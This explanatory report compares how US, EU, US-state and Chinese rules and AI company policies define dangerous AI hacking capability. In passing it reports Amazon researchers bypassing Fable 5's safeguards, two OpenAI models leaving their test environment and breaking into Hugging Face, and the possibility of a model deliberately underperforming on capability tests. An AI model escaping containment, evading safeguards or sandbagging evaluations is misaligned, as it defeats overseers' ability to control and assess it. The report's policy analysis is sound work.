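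None of this caused much trouble, because the order did not use those words to decide who had to report to the government. Until the Commerce Department wrote technical conditions, the duty applied to developers of any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences. These developers had to share the results of their safety tests, including tests of a model's ability to find vulnerabilities and develop exploits. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

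The US executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), classifies AI models by capability alone. A model becomes a "covered frontier model" when its "advanced cyber capabilities" pass a threshold, set by the director of the National Security Agency, on a classified benchmark. The order does not define "advanced cyber capabilities," and the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) expects the definition to emerge from within the classified process. Developers may ask officials whether a model qualifies. If it does, developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it.

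All of this is voluntary, and the order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing. Companies can tolerate a secret threshold when there is no penalty for ignoring it. If there were criminal penalties, prosecutors would face the same difficulty they had with the unpublished classification of Doli Pulungan's riflescopes.

### Europe's moving definition

The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", such as testing the models, reducing the risks and reporting serious incidents. A model is in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which Article 3 defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Because this threshold rises as the most advanced models improve, the best model of 2024 would not meet it today, even though it could do as much damage as before.

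A company can't easily apply such a definition to itself, so the legislators added a number. Under the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, officials presume that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure. According to the Act's recitals, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, this is an "initial threshold" that the authorities should adjust over time and supplement with benchmarks. The Commission can change the number, but the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, still has 10^25.

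The computing threshold and the legal definition now cover different groups of models. The research organization Epoch AI counted more than 30 models trained with over 10^25 operations by June 2025, and most of them could not have matched the best model at the time. The presumption still applies to every model above the threshold unless its provider can rebut it.

To do that, a provider notifies the Commission and argues that its model, because of its specific characteristics, poses no systemic risk. The Commission then decides whether the arguments are "sufficiently substantiated", according to EY (2025). Guidelines described by Technology's Legal Edge let the provider rely on evidence of what the model can do. This is a clever way to use capability tests in law, because it puts the burden of proof on the company, which has the weights, the engineers and the test results. But the company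 also has a reason to test without much effort, so the Commission needs people who can tell whether a low score reflects the model's limits or poor testing.

The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. This power can cover a small distilled model with unusual abilities, but only after someone has noticed them.

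The Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that providers can follow to show that they comply. Providers who sign its safety chapter must write a Safety and Security Framework. For each systemic risk, they set "risk tiers" defined by model capabilities and say which tiers they would accept. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. Cyber offense is one of the risks every signatory must assess, and the Code gives automated vulnerability discovery and exploit generation as examples. The Code also asks testers to try as hard to elicit a model's capabilities as realistic attackers would. But each provider chooses its own tests and tiers, so two companies can set different limits on exploit-writing and both comply.

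Even the less technical parts of the Code need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) legally analyzes a single commitment, about who at a provider is responsible for managing risk, and includes a detailed checklist.

The Commission could not enforce these duties until August 2, 2026. It can now inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). On August 24 the EU's AI Office sent providers its first formal requests for information. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, found the requests less simple than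 their title suggested.

The Commission has been under pressure since July, when OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had left their test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). By late November the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It could do this without first proving that any particular model has high-impact capabilities, so the definition of those capabilities remains largely untested.

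### Deaths and dollars in state law

American states have taken the lead on binding rules, and they define the danger by the harm that could result. California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, focuses on "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute to" the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

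Large numbers of casualties count under the law only if the model has also done one of a few listed things, such as giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. The law covers a cyberattack if the model carries it out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

Under that condition, the cyberattack clause probably doesn't apply if a criminal group asks a model for an exploit, checks that it works and uses it to shut down hospitals across a state, because people supervised the model throughout. The definition covers expert help with biological weapons but not with hacking. The NotPetya attack of 2017, which the White House blamed on Russia's military, caused about $10 billion in damage, far above California's figure. An AI-written version under the same human direction might still fall outside the definition.

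California's SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning, so a company can tell whether the law applies to it without estimating casualties. The law places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must write, publish and follow a framework that explains how they identify and handle catastrophic risks. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation.

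New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version that the legislature passed in June 2025 banned the release of a model that created an "unreasonable risk" of "critical harm," defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. A developer would have had to judge that risk before release and defend its judgment in court afterward. Governor Kathy Hochul's amendments dropped the ban and brought the text close to California's, including its threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

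Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, in 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. From 2028, it requires large developers to undergo an independent audit every year (Morrison Foerster, *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026), which the other two laws do not. An auditor can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, and may also notice that the company set its thresholds too high. But the auditor may not be able to do anything about the thresholds, because the company wrote them.

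### Which parts the laws leave blank

The six parts of a behavioral definition make it easier to see where each law is precise.

| Part | Entry 4E091 | 2023 order | EU AI Act and Code | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Weights of closed models | The model, even with safeguards | The model | The model and its developer |
| Behavior | None | Finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, among others | General ability; the Code adds cyber offense | Unsupervised cyberattack, among others |
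| Conditions | None needed | "Easily modified" | Provider chooses, guided by the Code | Developer chooses |
| Level | 10^26 operations | 10^26 for reporting; otherwise vague | 10^25 presumption; provider sets the tiers | 10^26 and $500 million to be covered; developer sets capability thresholds |
| Exclusions | Open models and weaker closed ones | None for defensive work | Models whose providers rebut the presumption | Information available elsewhere, lawful federal activity |
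| Who decides | Exporter, or the Bureau on request | Developer reports to the government | Provider notifies, Commission decides | Developer, subject to suit by the attorney general |

All four rules are exact about computing power, but none sets test conditions and a passing score for writing exploits. New York's law resembles California's here, and the audits in Illinois affect only who decides. The 2026 federal order may contain a precise score, but the public can't see it.

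### Why capability moved from the trigger to the duties

An early draft of SB 1047, California's AI safety bill of 2024, used a capability trigger. It covered models with performance similar to that of a model trained with 10^26 operations in 2024, as measured by common benchmarks. The sponsors later replaced this test with one based on the cost of training. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting in part that a focus on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialized models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, which has the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

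A practical reason to count compute is that a law requiring dangerous models to undergo testing can't easily use the test results to decide which models to test. Those models have to be identified first, preferably before training ends, and compute is one of the few things a developer knows that early. Revenue is another, and a revenue threshold spares universities and small firms the paperwork.

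The duty to publish a framework also changes what a state has to prove. If California sued a developer over a model that wrote exploits, its lawyers could use emails and test logs to show that the company skipped a test it had promised to run before release, or ran the test and ignored a result that exceeded the company's own threshold. They would not have to convince a jury that the model had a particular capability. This should satisfy judges who worry about fair notice, because the company wrote the commitments it is accused of breaking.

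When the law holds developers to their own promises, a cautious company takes on more legal risk than a careless one. A developer that promises to stop at the first working exploit can break that promise, while a competitor that promises only to "consider appropriate measures" will find it hard to break anything. SB 53 requires a framework to explain how the developer defines and assesses its thresholds but sets no minimum for them, so keeping them strict depends in large part on public criticism.

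### Is compute a good enough proxy?

The best argument for using compute is that it's hard to fake and easy to know early. Training a very large model takes thousands of chips running for months, which leaves a trail of contracts, electricity bills and server logs. A model might deliberately underperform on a capability test, but that wouldn't change the record of how much compute was used to train it. Few companies can afford such training runs, so a compute threshold exempts nearly everyone else.

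Verification is still harder than it was with encryption keys. An inspector who has only a model's weights can count the parameters but not the training data, and needs the developer's records to check the total computing power used in training.

The more serious objection is that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that matched OpenAI's o1, then among the best available, on several mathematics and coding tests. R1 was built on an earlier model, V3, which by DeepSeek's published figures used 37 billion parameters at a time and 14.8 trillion pieces of training text. By the Bureau's formula, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and the extra training for R1 added only a little. The total was therefore about one-thirtieth of the American threshold and one-third of the European one.

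DeepSeek's researchers also measured distillation directly. They trained a model with 32 billion parameters in two ways and tested both versions on a difficult American mathematics competition. The version that learned from R1's written answers solved 72.6% of the problems, compared with 47% for the version that practiced by trial and error, and it took far less computing to train. Results in mathematics don't prove that exploit-writing transfers equally well, but both tasks involve long chains of reasoning that a program can check.

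Even at the largest companies, more compute no longer reliably means a better model. Epoch AI estimated in September 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, an earlier model by six months that was weaker at most tasks. OpenAI had put more effort into the later stages of training, where extra compute brought larger gains. Training compute also doesn't account for improvements made after training, such as better software around the model (a "scaffold") or a thousand more attempts at the same target.

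Supporters of compute thresholds can accept most of this. If a threshold only determines which companies must test their models and publish the results, legislators can respond to a missed model by lowering the threshold or, as in Europe, by letting officials designate models individually. Missing a model would be much more serious under an export control. If 4E091 had been in force in January 2025, an American company with a closed model like R1 could have sent the weights almost anywhere without a license, however good the model was at breaking into computers.

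## What happened when the United States and China controlled AI for its hacking ability?

In 2026, the United States and China each moved to restrict AI because it could help people attack software. The US Commerce Department did so in June with a letter that named two products but did not define any ability. In October, China's commerce ministry instead proposed adding two kinds of AI hacking technology to a public list of controlled exports.

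### Eighteen days in June

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model but differ in their safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5 was for the general public and had the strongest safeguards the company had ever used. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small number of partners in Project Glasswing, its program for defensive security work.

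Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed an is-informed letter to Anthropic on Friday, June 12, after the government learned that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic now needed a license to export either model or give any foreign person access to it, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Harvard Law Review notes that "foreign" covered anyone who was neither a citizen nor a lawful resident of the United States, as well as organizations incorporated elsewhere. Fortune (2026) reported that the order applied to Anthropic's own foreign staff.

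The order required a license for foreign users and took effect at once. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, because online services usually have users' account and payment card details but not their passports. The company therefore shut off both models worldwide within hours, including for Americans.

In a second letter on June 26, Lutnick exempted certain "trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for Mythos 5. The letter did not address exemptions for Fable 5. For the next few days, some organizations could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, while nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5. This makes sense if officials trusted the chosen users more than the safeguards. Both products ran on the same model, so the restriction did not depend only on what the model could do.

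The control ended on June 30. *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Cyber Security News, 2026) quotes a letter in which Lutnick told Anthropic's chief compute officer, Tom Brown, that a license was "no longer required" for either model. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that Lutnick confirmed the change on X. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1.

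By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that monitors conversations and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also refuses ordinary coding and debugging requests more often. Researchers from the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models, quick warnings about serious bypasses, and computing power for official tests. In its account, Anthropic mentions no score that the safeguards had to reach before the department would lift the control, so another developer could not tell from the outcome what standard to meet.

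### A name in place of a definition

The letter imposed a license requirement on "Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Model and Claude Fable 5 Model". Anthropic's lawyers could tell which products it covered without running a test or interpreting a phrase such as "specially designed". In that narrow sense, the letter was more precise than any definition in the Wassenaar list or the AI laws.

A product name is less precise about which versions it covers. Developers retrain their models, change the filters and sell the result under the same name or a new one. If Anthropic had retrained Fable 5 in late June to be worse at attacking software, the name would still have applied. If it had released a better attacker under another name, the letter would not clearly have covered it. There was little danger of evasion, though, because the department had already threatened prosecution and could have sent another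 letter the next day.

The bigger gap concerned other companies' models. Anthropic reports that when it repeated the Amazon test, many weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. In the one case where Fable 5 had also written code to exploit a flaw, every model Anthropic tried could do the same, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model.

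The test suggests that the behavior in the Amazon report could not have served as a legal threshold. A rule that controlled every model able to do what Fable 5 did would have covered at least eight others, and foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 could have obtained the same exploit elsewhere. However, Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result, and one easy exploit is weak evidence of a model's limits. The company itself says Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model.

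Is-informed letters usually have a much smaller scope. According to Just Security, the department uses them to require licenses for dealings with particular buyers who may be involved in work on weapons of mass destruction, often before it publishes a broader rule. Such a letter can be short because the danger comes from the buyer, and the exporter only has to check a name. The June letter applied to nearly eight billion possible users, which Just Security calls unprecedented.

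Mayer Brown's lawyers thought the letter could be read narrowly or broadly. The narrow reading was that the department was worried about what these two models could produce. The broad reading was that it had claimed authority over AI models in general, so any company with foreign customers or engineers might need a license, particularly if it sold tools for finding software flaws. The difference would matter to a firm deciding whether to hire a Canadian engineer.

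### Two legal grounds

The department relied first on a section of the Export Control Reform Act, the 2018 law behind most American controls on commercial exports. The section lets officials place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. It suits AI models that can break into computers because they are so new, and Congress evidently wanted officials to be able to act before writing a permanent entry.

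The word "technology" is difficult to apply here because in export law it means information needed for some other item, such as a blueprint for a centrifuge. The letter did not specify which item anyone needed Fable 5 to build. One possibility was intrusion software, since the control list already covers technology for developing it. But people write intrusion software without Fable 5 every day, and a general model that also drafts contracts does not fit easily into a category meant for technical data. According to Mayer Brown, the department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. The official definition includes the word "models", but it has done so since at least 1996.

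The second ground was a military intelligence rule that lets the department require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown thinks public reports of the models' hacking ability gave officials some factual basis for seeing such a risk. But the firm found no precedent for using this rule to require a license for every foreigner in the world.

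The government could argue that restricting only Russians would be useless because a Russian intelligence officer would not register under his own name. That argument is reasonable for anonymous online accounts, but much weaker for Anthropic's foreign engineers, whom the company had interviewed and hired.

### Is answering a prompt an export?

When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model runs on a server and sends back text, but its weights stay on the server. The June letter treated this exchange as a "release" of the model, which legally allows the government to require a license. If the exchange isn't a release, the department could still control shipments of the weights, but not the service that nearly all customers use.

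The department's earlier statements support the opposite view. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, officials told companies that using cloud software remotely is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown says these opinions remained on the Bureau of Industry and Security's website. The Harvard Law Review also cites a 2016 rule in which the Bureau explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and neither is potential access. The 2025 framework for AI diffusion likewise controlled weights but not online access.

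Showing a model's weights to a foreign engineer who works directly with them probably does release technology, because the weights and the model's design together make a working model. The letter's legal basis was therefore strongest for Anthropic's own foreign staff, but the department exempted them from the Mythos 5 requirement after two weeks.

The government's best argument about ordinary users is that they could copy some of a model's ability through distillation, without seeing its weights. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese laboratories do this. The Harvard Law Review responds by comparing the situation to object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the rules exclude object code from the controls on releases to foreigners inside the United States.

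The comparison is legally sound but less convincing technically, given how well distillation worked in DeepSeek's experiment. Still, a user who asks for help with a spreadsheet is not distilling anything. A rule aimed at distillation would probably limit how many questions an account can ask, or forbid training on the answers, and it would not need to depend on where each user was born.

Alan Rozenshtein, the law professor who doubts that there is a general right to distribute weights, has suggested that an individual answer might be controlled technology if it contains information that someone needs to develop a controlled item. The user would clearly have received that information. This theory comes closer to controlling a behavior, because it would leave a soup recipe uncontrolled but might cover a detailed explanation of how to build intrusion software. But the developer would have to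 classify millions of answers a day, a much larger version of the problem Google described in 2015 when it counted its engineers' emails. The letter didn't use this theory, since it controlled both models regardless of what they wrote.

Congress has been considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the Bureau power over remote access to controlled items. Mayer Brown reads the bill as a sign that the Bureau doesn't already have that power, although legislators sometimes pass laws to confirm a power that an agency believes it already has. The Bureau's November 2026 rule on chips for data centers doesn't raise this question, because the controlled export is a physical object that crosses a border.

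### The Legion lawsuit

Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued the government in federal court in Washington on June 23. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026) quotes the company's claim to a "contractual right and license" to use the model. The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion asked a judge to vacate the order and planned to seek an injunction against its enforcement.

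Legion argued mainly that the department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it, including by treating access as an export. It also argued that the model and its answers were "informational materials", a category that includes books and that one of the main sanctions laws protects from government control.

Anthropic, which had the most at stake, negotiated, but Legion sued. The department withdrew the license requirement seven days later. Federal courts generally dismiss a case once the dispute is over, although they may continue if the government remains free to repeat what it did, and the department could plainly send such a letter again. Even so, any court would find it hard to review an 18-day order before it ends, and a company that depends on one model can lose its customers sooner than that.

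### The search for criteria

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed the executive order of June 2, which relies on voluntary testing and does not authorize mandatory licensing. Anthropic says it had worked with officials since late April on the approach behind that order. It then received a mandatory license requirement under a different law. The two measures are legally compatible because the Commerce Department's powers come from Congress, but a developer who had read only the order would not have expected the letter.

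Other developers adjusted quickly. On June 26, another AI company announced that it had shown its next models to the government and, at the government's request, was releasing them first to a small group of partners. Mayer Brown quotes the company's hope for "a repeatable process for future model releases". The company had received no public order, so officials influenced the release without having to define or prove anything.

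The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump signed with AI companies on September 29, is also voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. None of these three commitments requires anyone to decide how well a model must hack before the government should restrict it.

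Mayer Brown suggested a more formal route, in which the Bureau could identify the technical parameters that concern it and publish them under 0Y521, a temporary category for items that don't yet have a permanent entry on the control list. The Bureau used this category in January 2020 for software that trains neural networks to find objects in satellite images, and it listed the functions the software had to perform to be covered. A similar entry for exploit-writing models would be public and apply to every developer. Officials would also have to write the definition that they were able to leave out of the June letter.

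Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting criteria of their own after the shutdown. Their proposal gives a score to a "jailbreak", meaning a technique for getting past a model's safeguards, on four questions:

- How far does it take the user beyond what existing tools can do?
- How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
- How much skilled work does it take to turn the result into a real attack?
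- How easily can someone find or learn the technique?

The Amazon technique would have scored low on the first question if Anthropic is right that weaker models could do the same thing. That may be one reason the company likes the question, but it is also sensible, because a restriction achieves little when the same help is available elsewhere. The proposal is limited as a basis for law because it measures failures of safeguards. A model whose weights anyone can download has no reliable safeguards to get past, so it could be excellent at attacking hospitals and never receive a score.

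### China's draft list

China also had reason to consider controls. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, noted that GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, was almost as good as Anthropic's Mythos at finding software vulnerabilities. On July 7, Reuters reported that officials had met with Chinese AI companies to discuss restricting exports of advanced models, potentially including those with open weights.

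The result was Announcement No. 48 from China's commerce and science ministries, dated October 16. The official text, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号 就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》公开征求意见并对相关技术出口实施临时登记管理* (2026), proposes adding 40 technologies to China's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. Of these, 23 concern AI, 12 solar power and 5 medicine and biology. According to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University that translated the existing catalogue, nobody may export a prohibited technology under any circumstances, but a restricted technology may be exported if the authorities approve.

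The draft's two entries on hacking would prohibit exports of "AI-driven malicious code generation and mutation technology" and restrict "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery technology". Mutation here means rewriting a harmful program so that it does the same damage but no longer looks like the version that antivirus software can detect.

The ministry's spokesperson explained the reasons in Xinhua's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026). Malicious-code technology could help someone attack critical infrastructure, defense companies or government systems, and could do great harm if criminals or terrorists obtained it. Vulnerability discovery is less clearly harmful, because the owner of a system needs it as much as an attacker does. The draft reflects this difference by banning exports of malicious-code technology and requiring a license to export vulnerability-discovery technology.

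Writing an exploit could count as either vulnerability discovery or malicious code. An exporter could call it vulnerability discovery, since researchers use exploits to prove that flaws are real. An official could call it malicious code because it breaks into a computer. The first reading leads to a license application and the second to a complete ban. The word "malicious" doesn't settle the matter, because it usually describes a person's intent, which the code doesn't reveal.

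The spokesperson also left unclear whether the prohibition covers only autonomous technology, calling the technology "AI-driven" in one answer and "autonomously" AI-driven in a later one. A tool that writes malware only after a person has chosen the target and approved each step would meet the first description but perhaps not the second. California's legislators created a similar gap when they limited their cyberattack clause to attacks without meaningful human oversight.

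Numbers would help developers tell which models the hacking entries cover. The ministry says it has set specific technical indicators for most of the 40 technologies, and its statement includes one for solar power, a capacity of at least 30,000 tons of polysilicon a year on a single production line. A factory manager can check a line's specifications against that figure. The statement includes no number for either hacking entry, and a developer who has only the phrase "AI-assisted vulnerability discovery" can't tell how many flaws a model must find, or in what kind of software.

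The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state institute, has begun to measure this ability for a different purpose. In October, it published the first results of its test for AI agents that look for vulnerabilities. Sina's *中国信通院发布AI漏洞挖掘能力标尺，360图龙锋全国首个通过评估* (2026) reports that the test has 12 requirements, grouped under the variety of targets, the complexity of the tasks, the degree of automation and the accuracy of the findings. A system from the security company 360 was the first to pass. The ministries could borrow these headings for an export rule, but an exporter would want to fail the test to avoid needing a license, whereas 360 wanted to pass because a certificate helps to sell the product.

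The draft defines some AI agents by who uses them. It would prohibit exports of the core technology of agents that serve critical information infrastructure, national defense and central government work, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). An exporter can usually identify the user from a contract. However, this definition would cover a harmless scheduling assistant in a defense ministry but not a skilled hacking agent that a private firm sells to shops.

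### Three ways for a large model to qualify

For large models, the draft uses three tests, of which a model needs to meet only one: training compute of 10^26 operations, a size of 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten. The American export entry and California's law use the same compute figure.

The tests make up for some of one another's weaknesses. An inspector can count a model's parameters from its weights alone, but can't determine its training compute that way. The ranking can include a model like DeepSeek's R1, which fell far below the compute threshold. But someone has to maintain the ranking, and a model can drop out of it without losing any abilities, as can also happen under Europe's moving definition.

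None of the three tests measures hacking, so a model could qualify by being excellent at mathematics and translation. A small model built only to attack software would meet none of the tests, so whether the draft covers it would depend on the two hacking entries, whose wording is unclear.

### What the Chinese draft leaves out

The spokesperson said the basic test is whether restricted technology leaves China. The controls do not apply when a Chinese company uses a restricted large model to answer foreign customers' prompts through an online service or an app. The company needs a license to install the model on a foreign customer's servers. It can use an automatic license to run the model on its own cloud servers abroad, where the risk is easier to manage.

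China's ministry has answered the question that divides American lawyers, at least for large models. Its answer is much easier to apply, because a company knows whether it has sent the weights abroad. However, it lets a foreign criminal use a controlled model through the company's website. The ministry also didn't specify whether the same exclusion protects an online service that writes malicious code, since its statement mentions only restricted models and that technology would be prohibited.

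The draft also excludes products made with a controlled technology. The meaning is obvious for a solar panel, but for hacking it might mean that the draft controls a program that generates malware but not the malware itself, much as the Wassenaar entries control the launcher but not the exploit.

The draft does not cover technology already made public through open-source release or academic papers. Companies that want to publish AI technology as open source can get an automatic license, which the ministry says will let them export almost as soon as they report it. Joint research abroad and work on international standards get similar treatment.

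One part of the announcement applied immediately. Since October 16, exporters have had to register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or let a foreign owner take control of it. They must report the parties, the country involved, what the technology will do and its approximate value. Deals already under way must be registered too. Exporters decide whether a technology is on the list, and the ministry can order registration in other cases by notice. The requirement lasts until the final catalogue takes effect. The public had until November 15 to comment on the draft's scope, technical indicators and exemptions.

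### Applying the draft to GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, is a good test of the draft because anyone can download its weights. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) covered the draft and the release of the weights together in the week after the announcement. Suppose GLM-5.3 is at least as good as GLM 5.2 at finding vulnerabilities and can also write working exploits.

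The model's weights are currently public, so the draft doesn't cover them, and a foreign company can run the model without seeking approval from Beijing.

On the day before the release, Z.ai's lawyers would have had a much harder job, because the weights were not yet in the public domain and publishing them would send them abroad. If the lawyers classified GLM-5.3 as a restricted large model or as vulnerability-discovery technology, an automatic license would be enough. If they classified it as technology for generating malicious code, the export would be prohibited, and the automatic license for open-source projects probably could not help, because a prohibited technology can't get a license at all. They might also conclude that the two hacking entries cover only specialized tools and methods, not a general model. All of these readings fit the names of the entries.

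The exclusion makes too much depend on when a model is published. The final catalogue would not cover a dangerous model published before it takes effect, while a more cautious developer that waited could face a ban on the same ability. The exclusion is still reasonable, because no license requirement can recall a file that thousands of people have copied. American export rules have an exception for published software for much the same reason, and an analysis in the Harvard Law Review suggested that Anthropic might have been able to use it.

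### Naming a product or describing a behavior

The two governments' rules would treat the same transactions quite differently.

| Transaction | US letter of June 12, for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Chinese draft, for a restricted large model |
|---|---|---|
| A foreign customer sends prompts online | License | No license |
| The developer installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | License | License |
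| The developer runs the model on its own servers abroad | License | Automatic license available |
| A foreign engineer uses the model inside the country | License | Probably no license, since nothing leaves the country |
| A competitor sells an equally capable model | Not covered | Covered if it meets the same tests |

The American letter came without warning to Anthropic and left competitors guessing whether they would be next. Its text became public only because Bloomberg obtained and published it four days later. The Chinese draft named the controlled technologies and gave every company a month to object. But its hacking entries give companies less notice than they appear to, because a company can read "malicious code generation" carefully and still not know whether its coding model qualifies.

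A letter is much faster than a list entry. The Commerce Department stopped access to two models within hours, whereas the Chinese ministries took more than three months to get from reported talks to a draft. If a model were helping criminals shut down power stations, a government could not reasonably wait for public comments. The department also removed its control with a single letter, while a badly worded entry stays on a list until officials revise it. China's interim registration is a useful compromise, since officials learn at once who is exporting what, and companies can keep trading while debate over the wording continues.

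The Chinese approach is fairer between companies, at least as written. Two developers with the same model should get the same answer, and either can cite the text if an official treats it worse. Anthropic could only point out that eight other models wrote the same exploit, and the letter contained no rule that made this relevant.

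## How do AI companies word their thresholds for dangerous cyber capability?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each written a policy on when a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection, and OpenAI has applied its cyber threshold to models that people now use. Neither the US nor the Chinese government has published a test for when a model is too good at hacking. The companies' policies were voluntary at first, but California requires large developers to publish and follow such policies, so a judge may one day have to interpret their wording.

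### What OpenAI promises at High and at Critical

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations". The framework gives two examples: automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", and automating the "discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities". It introduces them with the word "including", so a model could qualify in other ways.

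A model with tools reaches Critical if it can find and write working zero-day exploits "of all severity levels" for "many hardened real-world critical systems" "without human intervention". It also reaches Critical if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal.

At the High level, OpenAI promises to secure the model against theft and to add safeguards before releasing it. It also promises that, before large-scale use inside the company, it will add safeguards against the model acting on its own. At the Critical level, it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls good enough for that level.

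OpenAI uses both test scores and judgment to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Staff run automated tests with "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen in advance as a sign that the model may have crossed. They send the results to a Safety Advisory Group of OpenAI leaders, which uses "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to make a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members and can act without waiting for the group, although the board may reverse a decision.

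### Anthropic's comparisons and Google's harm test

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on July 8. It combines industry-wide recommendations with a roadmap for Anthropic's own safety work and risk reports that outside reviewers examine. The first version, from 2023, relied more on thresholds. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, that version matched capability levels to required protections, and Anthropic promised to pause development if it could not put the protections in place in time.

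The 2024 and 2025 versions of Anthropic's policy set no formal threshold for hacking. They listed cyber operations as an ability to investigate, because Anthropic did not yet know where to draw the line. In 2026 Anthropic has often judged models by comparing them with one another. The system card for Claude Sonnet 5, the safety report published with the model, describes it as "significantly less capable at cyber tasks than Mythos 5". Anthropic therefore gave it safeguards similar to those on Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, two older models that were better at hacking than Sonnet 5 but much worse than Mythos 5.

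The later card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 follows the same pattern. Anthropic reports that the two models have the strongest overall cyber capabilities of any it had released, that they match or beat Mythos 5 across its internal tests, and that Mythos 5.1 is far ahead of Claude Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests in the card. Anthropic used "threshold" in its ordinary sense when it launched Fable 5 in June and wrote that Mythos-class models had "reached a threshold where they present significant risks".

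Comparing two models is a practical way to choose safeguards, since engineers can run the same tests on both and see which does better. This approach would be hard to turn into law because a competitor can't make the comparison without access to Mythos 5 with its safeguards off. A rule for models "about as good as Mythos 5" would also raise the same kind of dispute as the one over which drugs are "substantially similar."

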